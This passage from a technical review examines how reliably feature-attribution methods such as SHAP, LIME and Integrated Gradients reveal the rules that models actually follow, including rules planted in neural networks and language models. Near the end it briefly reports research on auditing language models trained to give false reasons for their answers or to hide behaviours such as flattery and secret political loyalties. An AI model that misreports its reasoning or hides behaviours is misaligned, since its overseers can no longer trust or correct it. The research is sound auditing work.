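When *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 1, it is ½(0 − ¼) + ½(0 − ½) = −⅜.

For XOR, the average output is ½, and knowing one feature leaves it at ½, so only the second term of the formula contributes. When both features are 1, φ₁ = ½(½ − ½) + ½(0 − ½) = −¼. The table gives φ₁ for every case.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | AND | XOR | XNOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | ⅜ | −¼ | ¼ |
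| 1 | 0 | ⅛ | ¼ | −¼ |
| 0 | 1 | −⅜ | ¼ | −¼ |
| 0 | 0 | −⅛ | −¼ | ¼ |
| Mean absolute value | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rules treat both features alike, so *x*₂ also averages 0.25. All three models have the same scores and therefore the same ranking, a tie.

The welfare benefit's patient-distance rule is an XNOR. If *x*₁ means "in-patient" and *x*₂ means "lives within 50 miles", an applicant meets the condition when both are true or neither is. A network that learned this rule backwards would compute XOR. It would be wrong in every case that depends on the rule, but its feature ranking would be the same as a correct network's.

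Permutation importance distinguishes AND from XOR, but not XOR from XNOR. Shuffling *x*₁ changes its value in half the cases. Under XOR or XNOR, every change flips the output, so a perfect model's accuracy falls to 50%. Under AND, a change matters only when *x*₂ is 1, so accuracy falls to 75%. Individual SHAP values distinguish all three rules because their signs and sizes differ, but anyone who has all four cases could read the rule from the outputs.

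### Background data and correlated features

Hwang, Lee and colleagues explain in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) that the choice of background data is part of the definition of the quantity SHAP estimates. The choice therefore affects more than the precision of the estimate. *RelShap* (2026) describes two common ways to fill in the absent features. The marginal method draws them from the data as a whole, which is simple but breaks their relations with the features that are present. The conditional method draws them from cases similar to the one being explained, which preserves those relations but requires estimating them, and the estimate may be wrong. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional method, then approximated it by assuming that the features are independent. Most software uses the marginal method.

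The free-travel file shows how much this can matter. Everyone aged 65 or over has a library card, nobody younger does, and the model approves anyone with a card. Suppose that half of the applicants have one, so the average output is ½. For a cardholder the output is 1, which leaves ½ to divide between card and age:

| Method | Expected output when only age is known | Score for card | Score for age |
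| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

The conditional method gives age half the credit, although the model never uses age. The marginal method correctly gives age no credit, but only because it runs the model on 70-year-olds without cards, and the file contains no such people.

Such invented cases can also hide a feature that the model uses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a model of two features whose data all lie on a ring. Its output on the ring depends on feature 1, yet the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point there. The marginal method also runs the model off the ring, and they chose its outputs there so that the contributions cancel. They propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values. They proved that if a feature's SHAP values are then zero everywhere, the model doesn't depend on that feature.

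The guarantee is weaker when a feature's score is small but not zero. If the model has *d* features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the feature's mean absolute score on the shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below *d*²ε. With 64 features and a score of 0.0001, this bound is 0.41. A function that always returns ½ also ignores the feature, and its squared error is never more than 0.25, so the bound gives no information here.

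When two features are correlated, training may settle on either one by chance, so a ranking that is right about one model can be wrong about another that is equally accurate. The existence of many equally accurate models that compute their answers differently is called model multiplicity. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that under such correlation no ranking can be faithful to every model, stable when someone retrains the model, and complete, meaning that it orders all the features. For example, if one credit model relies mainly on income and an equally accurate one relies mainly on the ratio of debt to income, a ranking that stays the same for both is wrong about at least one of them.

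Feature-attribution rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but it meant reporting interchangeable features as tied. The instability is a good reason not to infer the domain's rules from one model's ranking. It doesn't make the ranking a faulty explanation of that model, because models that use different features should have different rankings.

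A ranking can also change while the model stays fixed. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP with a fresh sample of 100 background cases each time, the number used in SHAP's official tutorials. For one loan applicant, whom the model rejected with high confidence, the top three features in two runs had no overlap. Condensing the background data by clustering made the runs more alike but could also move the scores far from those computed with all the training data.

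*The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) warns that SHAP may undervalue informative features that share information with others. The paper applies SHAP to a network that predicts whether a quark or a gluon produced a spray of particles. Two of the network's inputs are strongly anti-correlated, and SHAP varies one while leaving the other unconstrained.

### SHAP and LIME on the welfare-benefit networks

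Steging and colleagues tested whether SHAP and LIME could reveal the faults they had found with dedicated test sets. They computed SHAP values on 500 type A cases, in which ineligible applicants usually fail several conditions, and plotted the 20 features with the highest mean scores. The table describes the networks with one hidden layer and gives their accuracy on the patient-distance set, where always answering yes scores 50%.

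| Training data | Sex | Patient type | Distance | Patient-distance accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400 type A cases | Not in top 20 | Not in top 20 | Level with noise | 50.05% |
| 2,400 type B cases | Fairly low | High | High | 85.77% |
| 50,000 type A cases | Low | High | High | 64.44% |
| 50,000 type B cases | Above noise | High | High | 97.17% |

SHAP clearly showed the fault in the network trained on 2,400 type A cases. It also ranked most of the 12 relevant features above the 52 noise features.

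When the network was trained on 50,000 type A cases, however, patient type and distance ranked highly even though it was right on only 64.44% of the patient-distance set. It used both features but combined them wrongly. The ranking was similar for the network trained on 50,000 type B cases, although that network had nearly mastered the rule. Steging and colleagues conclude that a network can be highly accurate and give importance to the right features without having a sound rationale.

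The scores for sex are ambiguous for a different reason. Sex affects eligibility only between the ages of 60 and 64, so it should score low even in a network that applies the age-gender rule perfectly. A low score can't distinguish that network from one that ignores sex.

Steging and colleagues also examined 120 LIME explanations, ten for each combination of network depth, data type and training-set size. None contradicted the SHAP results, but how strongly this supports those results depends on how often the two methods would agree anyway.

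In one example, an 84-year-old woman lives 74 miles from the hospital where her husband is an out-patient, and has paid four of her five contributions. The network trained on 50,000 type A cases correctly accepted her. SHAP and LIME both counted the missed contribution against her, which makes sense, but gave little weight to patient type and distance. Under the benefit's rules, she would lose her entitlement if her husband were an in-patient, so the low scores suggested a fault that was hidden in the average over 500 cases.

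### Why equal attributions can hide different behaviour

Steging and colleagues tested particular networks, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that the problem is general for methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores for a case add up to the model's output for that case minus its average output. Linearity means that if a model's output is the sum of separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the case.

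A model with age as its only feature is enough to show the idea. By completeness, the score for age is the output minus the average output. Suppose that applicants are spread evenly over the ages 50 to 89:

| Model | Ages accepted | Average output | Score for age at 70 | Output at 69 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 65–89 | 25/40 | 0.375 | Yes |
| B | 50–54 and 70–89 | 25/40 | 0.375 | No |

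Both models accept a 70-year-old, and age has the same attribution score in both, but model A would still accept the person at 69 and model B would not. Changing which people in their early fifties are accepted was enough to make the scores equal.

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for any two behaviours near a case, provided that the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model's output is flat or changing near the case. Let specificity be the guaranteed rate of right answers for flat models, and sensitivity the guaranteed rate for changing ones. Then

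specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than guessing without looking at the model.

The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tried to infer from attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether small changes to the feature would affect the output much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, sometimes did much better on the tables but not on the images.

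The main results are for changes of up to a tenth of a feature's range, and Bilodeau and colleagues found similar results with limits from a hundredth to half of the range. Both questions concern the model's behaviour around a case, whereas SHAP compares the case with the average. The results therefore count against using SHAP to locate an age limit or a distance threshold. They are less relevant to checking whether a model uses a yes-or-no feature such as patient type, because the theorem assumes features with more than a few possible values.

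Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs instead. For a single feature, they proved that *n* random queries detect a change in output of size ε, within a distance δ of the case, with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ,

where *L* limits how steeply the output can change. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five queries give 92%. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features varied together, and ten features need about 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%. A sharp threshold makes *L* very large, which weakens the guarantee, but a tester who knows the rule doesn't need random queries, only cases on either side of the threshold.

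### How researchers judge faithfulness

If attributions can mislead, we want to measure how faithful they are. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several criteria, including three common ones. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the predicted class.

Infidelity measures how well the attributions predict changes in the score. It subtracts a random perturbation *I* from the input and averages the squared error:

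infidelity = E[(φ·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²],

where φ·*I* is the sum of the attributions multiplied by the changes in their features. Lower is better.

The other two criteria evaluate a set *R* of selected features, often the few with the highest attributions:

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept),

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed).

Low sufficiency is good because it means the selected features alone almost reproduce the score, and high comprehensiveness is good because it means the score drops sharply without them.

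Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Their example is a model whose score is 20 when all four of its features are present. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. When only two features remain, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. The perturbations used to calculate infidelity each remove one feature. The table compares three attributions.

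| Attributions to features 1–4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution does best on each criterion. The one that exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature has the worst sufficiency, since features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1 out of 20. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't peculiar.

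Shanklin and colleagues think the criteria for faithfulness disagree because it is unclear exactly what an attribution means about the model. They don't conclude that faithfulness is meaningless, since the setting in which people use an attribution can justify one reading over another. They apply this to US lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values that compare the applicant with an approved reference applicant. The setting supports a reference close to the approval threshold, because the lender's notice should explain why the applicant fell short.

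Shanklin and colleagues see a case both for splitting the effect of factors that act together and for counting it in full for each factor, and they leave the choice open. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the factors named.

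Their approach gives a clearer answer for domain rules, because the claim that a network applies a particular rule is definite enough to test. For the 50-mile limit, the relevant comparisons are between applicants on either side of 50 miles who meet all the other conditions. A faithfulness criterion built from those comparisons would amount to a dedicated test set.

### Legal experts and extracted passages

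Explanations of a text model's predictions often consist of passages instead of scores. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* examines two methods that extract such passages from European Court of Human Rights cases to explain the predictions of a LEGAL-BERT model. MaRC searches for a short set of passages that preserves the prediction when kept and undermines it when removed. ISR tries several attribution methods on each case and keeps the passages that change the prediction most when masked.

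The study rescaled sufficiency and comprehensiveness so that higher is better. MaRC scored 0.61 on sufficiency and 0.78 on comprehensiveness, ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, and scoring words at random gave 0.25 and 0.45. Part of MaRC's lead comes from its search, which directly rewards passages for being sufficient and comprehensive.

A legal expert then read only the extracted passages from ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, and judged whether they supported that outcome and were enough to reach it. ISR's passages met neither criterion in nine cases, and MaRC's met neither in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". Another expert had selected whole paragraphs, or long continuous parts of them, by hand. These were far more sufficient than MaRC's passages, although they contained fewer words in total.

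The expert judged only whether the passages were plausible, so the verdict doesn't show that they misrepresent the model. LEGAL-BERT may have relied on legally meaningless fragments, in which case the explanations were faithful and the problem was in the model, or the methods may have picked out the wrong words. The faithfulness scores can't settle this because they conflict. ISR did better than MaRC in a different test, which removes the highest-scoring words, retrains the model and measures the loss in performance. With ten cases and one expert, the study is also too small to give a reliable failure rate.

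### What rankings are good for

Rankings are most useful for finding features that a model uses but shouldn't. If a model ignores a feature, changing that feature's value never changes the output, so the feature's exact SHAP value with marginal background data is zero. A score well above the estimation error is therefore strong evidence that the model uses the feature. In the blood-pressure model, critics could see from the drugs near the top of the ranking where to look for leakage. In the free-travel example, a high score for the library card would be enough reason to run the model on a 70-year-old without one.

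A low score for a feature that should matter is a weaker lead, as the scores for sex show, but following it up takes little work. When patient type was missing from the top 20, the obvious next step was to test the patient-distance rule.

A high score for the right feature is the weakest evidence that a model has learned a rule, though people may find it the most reassuring. Even if SHAP ranks every feature of a planted rule at the top, the model may use the wrong threshold or apply the rule backwards.

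## How often do these methods recover a planted rule?

People ask for explanations of a model because they don't know what it does, but they need to know that to judge whether an explanation is right. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call this the paradox of explanation evaluation in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. Researchers can avoid it by planting a rule, which means making a model follow a rule they chose and then checking whether an explanation method with no access to the rule finds it.

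Planting a rule in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model learns it. Bench-Capon's networks, for example, ignored some of the conditions used to generate their training data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label from those that influence the model's output. A planted rule is therefore a fair test of these methods only if researchers confirm that the model follows it.

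### Rules planted in five language models

*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) tested rule extraction on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B, all now more than two years old. The results below come from the study's 2026 revision. Each model explained between 4,179 and 10,544 topics on climate, health and gender equality.

Rule extractors take numbers as input, so Sovrano converted the texts into scores. Each model rated every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, such as how common, positive, controversial or interdisciplinary it is. Software measured each explanation's length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity. The same model also rated the explanation for slanted framing, information overload and oversimplification.

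A separate program applied the planted rules. It looked up a topic's scores and added an instruction to the prompt if they met a condition:

| Rule set | Condition | Added instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-feature | Commonality at most 4 | Answer in one sentence (otherwise in several paragraphs) |
| Conjunctive | Commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3 | Write several paragraphs |
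| | Positivity at least 4 | Also use subjective, negative framing |
| Non-convex | As in the conjunctive set, plus interdisciplinarity of 1, 3 or 5 | Also use convoluted language |

The last set is called non-convex because the scores that trigger the convoluted language (1, 3 and 5) have gaps between them, so any range that includes all three also includes 2 and 4.

Sovrano paired each condition with every output score it should affect, such as "uncommon and positive" with length. This gave three single-feature, five conjunctive and six non-convex pairs. With 14 pairs in each of five models, there were 70 planted rules to recover.

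### Measuring recovery

An extracted rule is an exact match if it concerns the same output score as the planted rule, uses the same dimensions and has equivalent thresholds. Ratings are whole numbers, so "above 2.5" is equivalent to "at least 3".

Extractors return ranked lists, and a rule at the top is more useful than one in 900th place. The mean reciprocal rank takes this into account. If *r*(*g*) is the position of the first exact match for planted rule *g*, and *G* is the set of planted rules, then

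MRR@*k* = (1/|*G*|) Σ 1/*r*(*g*),

where a rule adds nothing if its first match is below position *k*. Suppose that a method lists one planted rule first and another fourth, and misses a third. Its MRR@10 is (1 + ¼ + 0)/3 = 0.42, and its MRR@1 is ⅓. MRR@1 is simply the share of planted rules that the method ranked first.

Sovrano also measured functional match, which is how closely the cases picked out by the top-ranked rules agree with those that meet the planted condition. This ignores which features the rules mention. The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), here on its usual scale with a maximum of 1. For example, suppose that the planted condition is "uncommon and positive" and the extracted rule is "uncommon and not controversial":

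| | Extracted rule applies | Extracted rule doesn't apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted condition holds | 160 | 40 |
| Planted condition doesn't hold | 40 | 760 |

The coefficient multiplies the two kinds of agreement, subtracts the product of the two kinds of disagreement, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

MCC = (160 × 760 − 40 × 40) / √(200 × 200 × 800 × 800) = 0.75.

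The extracted rule names the wrong second feature, so its reciprocal rank is 0.

### The RuleSHAP algorithm

RuleFit, which turns the paths of many small trees into rules and then selects among them, was one of Sovrano's baselines. Ordinary boosting can rank the right conditions too low when they matter only in combination. Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, therefore uses SHAP to steer RuleFit towards important features. (*Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* describes a different method with the same name.) It works in four steps:

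1. It computes SHAP values for every topic. Each dimension's weight is the mean of its absolute SHAP values plus their standard deviation, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. SHAP needs outputs for altered ratings, but nobody can write a topic to fit an arbitrary set of ratings, so the method borrows the output of the most similar real topic.
2. It grows 300 trees with up to five levels each. At each level it considers about one dimension, and dimensions with larger SHAP weights are more likely to be drawn.
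3. It selects rules with a LASSO regression whose penalty is α Σ |*w*ⱼ| / (ρⱼ + ε). Here *w*ⱼ is the coefficient of rule *j*, ρⱼ is the average SHAP weight of the dimensions in the rule, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.
4. It ranks the remaining rules by |*w*ⱼ|. RuleFit also multiplies by √(*s*(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the share of cases the rule covers, which pushes down rules that cover few cases.

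SHAP thus affects both how the trees are grown and which rules are selected. In the first step, it can make a path more likely to include the dimensions that a planted rule needs. Suppose a path has five questions, each about a dimension drawn at random, and the rule needs two of the 11 dimensions. If all dimensions are equally likely, both appear on the path about 12% of the time. If SHAP gives each of the two a weight of 0.3, they both appear about 67% of the time. In the selection step, a rule whose dimensions have an average weight of 0.3 gets about a sixth of the penalty of a rule whose dimensions average 0.05.

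If SHAP gives the weight to the wrong dimensions, both steps make recovery less likely. Sovrano's proofs cover only the favourable case.

### How many rules came back

RuleSHAP uses SHAP in two ways, and Sovrano also tested versions that leave out one of them. The counts below are calculated from the scores reported for each model.

| Method | Planted rules ranked first, out of 70 | MRR@1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
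| Single decision tree | 0 | 0 |
| RuleFit | 22 | 0.314 |
| RuleSHAP without SHAP in either step | 13 | 0.186 |
| RuleSHAP with SHAP only in rule selection | 13 | 0.186 |
| RuleSHAP with SHAP only in tree growing | 33 | 0.471 |
| RuleSHAP | 40 | 0.571 |

Using SHAP to select rules made no difference unless SHAP had already influenced the trees, presumably because only rules that the trees produced can be selected.

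RuleSHAP still failed to rank 30 of the 70 planted rules first, and reading further down its lists would have helped little. The lists contained between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, but the average MRR@10 was only 0.63. Most misses had the right output score or direction but at least one wrong condition or threshold.

The next table gives MRR@1 by type of rule. For SHAP alone, a success means only that a relevant dimension ranked first.

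| Type of planted rule | RuleFit | RuleSHAP | SHAP ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-feature | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Conjunctive | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Non-convex | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Overall, SHAP's score for ranking a relevant dimension first was 0.42 on each GPT model and 0.33 on each Llama model. This is better than chance, since a random ranking of 11 dimensions would put one of two relevant ones first 18% of the time. But SHAP did surprisingly badly on the simplest rule, which used only commonality. It ranked commonality first for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but its scores correspond to second place for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fourth for Llama-3.1 70B and seventh for Llama-3.1 8B.

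SHAP may have missed the rule in some of these cases because the planted instruction hardly showed in the outputs, so no method that relies on outputs could be expected to find it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the statistical link between commonality and length under this rule was 0.87 for GPT-4o mini but only 0.15 for Llama-3.1 8B.

The non-convex scores are also hard to interpret. That set takes its length and framing conditions from the conjunctive set, so not all six pairs involve a condition with gaps. An extracted rule gives one continuous range per dimension, so it can't represent "1, 3 or 5". Yet RuleSHAP scored 1.00 on GPT-4o for the six pairs with software-measured outputs, which include reading difficulty. The matching process must have accepted a rule that captured only part of the reading difficulty condition.

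Much of RuleSHAP's advantage over RuleFit comes from the outputs that the language model judged. For the 30 planted rules with software-measured outputs, RuleSHAP ranked 22 first and RuleFit ranked 17 first. For the 40 with judged outputs, the counts were 18 and 5. Sovrano treats the judged outputs as supplementary because the judge may be biased. Without those outputs, RuleSHAP's lead over RuleFit in MRR@1 falls from 82% to 29%.

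### The right cases with the wrong rule

RuleFit and RuleSHAP were almost equal on functional match, although RuleSHAP recovered nearly twice as many exact rules. Their top-ranked rules had median MCCs of 0.75 and 0.76, respectively. Combining the top ten rules raised the medians to 0.82 and 0.83.

RuleFit must often have found rules that picked out many of the right topics using different conditions from those in the planted rule, which can easily happen when features are correlated. Such a rule predicts which of these topics get long answers nearly as well as the planted one, but it will give an auditor who reads it a false idea of what triggers the behaviour.

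Functional match therefore can't stand in for rule recovery. Sovrano recommends treating extracted rules as hypotheses and testing them on altered inputs.

### How realistic the test was

A separate program decided when each planted condition held, and the language models only had to follow an instruction such as "write several paragraphs". They didn't learn the conditions or need to evaluate them. The true rule is therefore certain, but the results show only that an extractor can recover a condition imposed from outside. A condition that a network learns in training may be less clearly defined.

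The extractors also used the same ratings that the program used to trigger the rules. Commonality was already one of their 11 columns, and its five possible ratings left only four places for a threshold. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would have to guess which dimensions to rate, and if the real trigger was missing from the list, no extracted rule could match it exactly.

The audited model produces the ratings, so they reflect what it classes as common or positive. They also depend somewhat on the prompt's wording. When Sovrano rephrased the rating prompts for 80 topics, the ratings agreed exactly in 87.5% of comparisons. The recovery rates are therefore best read as results under favourable conditions.

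### Rules learned in training

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules through training, because a tool could recover a rule given in the prompt just by reading it. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to answer yes or no according to randomly generated decision trees. Each tree used one to four of ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. The team kept only models that followed their tree on more than 95% of validation cases.

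For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten cases with the model's answers and wrote a rule. Another language model then used that rule to predict the answers to 90 more cases. In some runs, GPT-5.1 also received the output of a tool that examines the model's internals. The most helpful tool was relevance patching, a gradient-based feature attribution method. The table gives percentages for models that were not trained to explain themselves. Field F1 measures how well the fields in the written rule match those in the planted one.

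| Fields in planted rule | Accuracy, cases only | Accuracy, with attribution | Field F1, cases only | Field F1, with attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 92.5 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 90.4 | 75.5 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 70.9 | 44.5 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 34.0 | 56.7 |

With four fields, the attribution raised field F1 by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6, and accuracy stayed close to chance. Knowing the right fields wasn't enough to reconstruct the thresholds and how they combine. A tree with four fields has 16 end points, so ten cases can't cover them all, which explains part of the failure. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the auditor choose which cases to try.

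They also trained some models to give false reasons for their answers, citing fields that the rule didn't use. Using these reasons lowered average accuracy from 75.0% with the cases alone to 73.1%. When the models gave true reasons, accuracy rose to 81.8%, higher than with any of the internal tools.

How often a method recovers a planted behaviour depends partly on how researchers trained the behaviour into the model. *AuditBench* (2026) covers 56 language models with hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret political loyalties. Auditors found the behaviours more easily in models trained on documents than in models trained on demonstrations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether success on implanted behaviours carries over to those that arise naturally.

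### Planted shortcuts in images

An older kind of test plants a spurious signal in the training data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model had learned to rely on the signal, they added the same signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the planted signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

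They then compared attribution maps of tagged images with a map that highlights only the tag. The maximum similarity is 1, and two unrelated images score close to 0.

| Method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dog photos, model relies on tag | Dog photos, normal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
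| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. In the dog photos, the scores were nearly the same for both kinds of model. The methods did worse on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew where to look.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Participants who had not been warned about spurious signals gave a model that relied on one a median rating of 3 with any of three kinds of explanation and 4 with none. Among those who had been warned, only the users of TCAV rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV tests a model for a concept that the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some explanations may reveal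 unknown signals.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) examined the false alarms more closely. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. One version had a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another had it on half of each, and the third had none. The AUC of the networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal, so they had learned to use it as a shortcut.

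Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. Their maps resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network.

The maps may still have been faithful, since the networks trained without watermarks also became slightly less accurate on watermarked photographs, so the watermark may have influenced their outputs too. But one can't tell from a highlighted watermark whether a network learned to treat it as a sign of a dog. That requires adding or removing the watermark and seeing whether the answer changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the tag.

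*Hide and Seek* (2026) reports a better result for a method that scores concepts. As its researchers planted a shortcut in more of the training images, the networks became less accurate on clean images and the scores for real concepts fell too. The correlation between accuracy and these scores was 0.85 on one image collection and 0.82 on another. This is evidence of a trend across several networks, but an auditor usually has only one network and no clean version to compare it with. The audio study by Bolaños and colleagues, which identified most of the planted sounds its models had learned, is closer to an auditor's situation.

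A map of a test image also can't highlight a cue that the image lacks. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers put a red square on the training images of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep for cows when the square was missing. They found the square by tracing these errors to the most influential training images and highlighting the important parts of those images.

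### When the true answer depends on a definition

Even when researchers fully control the data, they have to define the correct attribution. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a network on three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They defined a feature's true importance as the change in the network's output when the feature drops by one step. They then measured how much each method's scores overlapped with these values, where 1 is a perfect match. Simple gradients scored 0.98, Integrated Gradients 0.64, KernelSHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

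Gradients had a built-in advantage because they measure the response to a tiny change, which is almost exactly how the study defined true importance. KernelSHAP compared each case with a baseline of zeros, so its score may be lower partly because it measured something different. On bird silhouettes, where the true importance of a wing or beak was the effect of removing it, no method scored above 0.38.

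## How much evidence is agreement between methods?

Except in experiments where researchers plant the rule, nobody has the true rule to compare an explanation with, so people often run several methods and see whether the results agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use methods such as SHAP and LIME at work. Of these, 22 nearly always applied more than one method to the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

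### Six measures of agreement

The data scientists wanted to know whether two explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. They didn't compare the scores themselves, because each method has its own scale. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The invented example below shows two explanations of one decision by a model with five features. A plus means the feature counted in the applicant's favour.

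| Position | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Age (+) | Age (+) |
| 2 | Distance (+) | Distance (−) |
| 3 | Capital (−) | Sex (+) |
| 4 | Contributions (+) | Capital (−) |
| 5 | Sex (+) | Contributions (+) |

Four of the measures use only the top *k* features, and *k* is 4 here. The last column gives the average for explanations with random orders and signs.

| Measure | Definition | Example | Chance |
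| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* that appears in both lists | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Rank agreement | Share in both lists at the same position | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in both lists with the same position and sign | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient over all features | 0.7 | 0 |
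| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/[*n*(*n*² − 1)], where *d* is the difference between a feature's positions in the two rankings and *n* is the number of features. Kendall's tau, another common measure, rescales pairwise agreement to run from −1 to 1. Here tau is 0.6.

Agreement between the same two explanations ranges from 0.25 to 0.8, depending on the measure. A feature agreement of 0.75 is the lowest possible value when each explanation lists four of the same five features, because the two lists must share at least three.

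Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features on COMPAS, a dataset about US criminal defendants. They found somewhat higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other measures, but those two also have the highest chance levels, 0.71 and 0.5.

### Agreement by chance

Two random top-*k* lists from *n* features share *k*²/*n* features on average, because each of the *k* features in one list has a *k*/*n* chance of being in the other. The welfare-benefit data have 64 features, so two random top-ten lists share 100/64, or about 1.6, on average. They share four or more about 4% of the time.

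An overlap of eight would therefore rule out chance, but it might still be weak evidence about the order of the features. If both methods can tell the 12 relevant features from the 52 noise features, but each puts the 12 in random order, their top-ten lists would share an average of 8.3 features (100/12). The right null distribution depends on which claim the agreement is meant to support.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives a real example from credit risk, in which SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. Kendall's tau for the order of those eight was only 0.43, which means the two methods agreed on the order of 20 of the 28 pairs. Chance would give 14, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Even the tau of 0.43 overstates the agreement, because it covers only the shared features and so leaves out LIME's top feature, owning a home, which ranked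 eleventh under SHAP.

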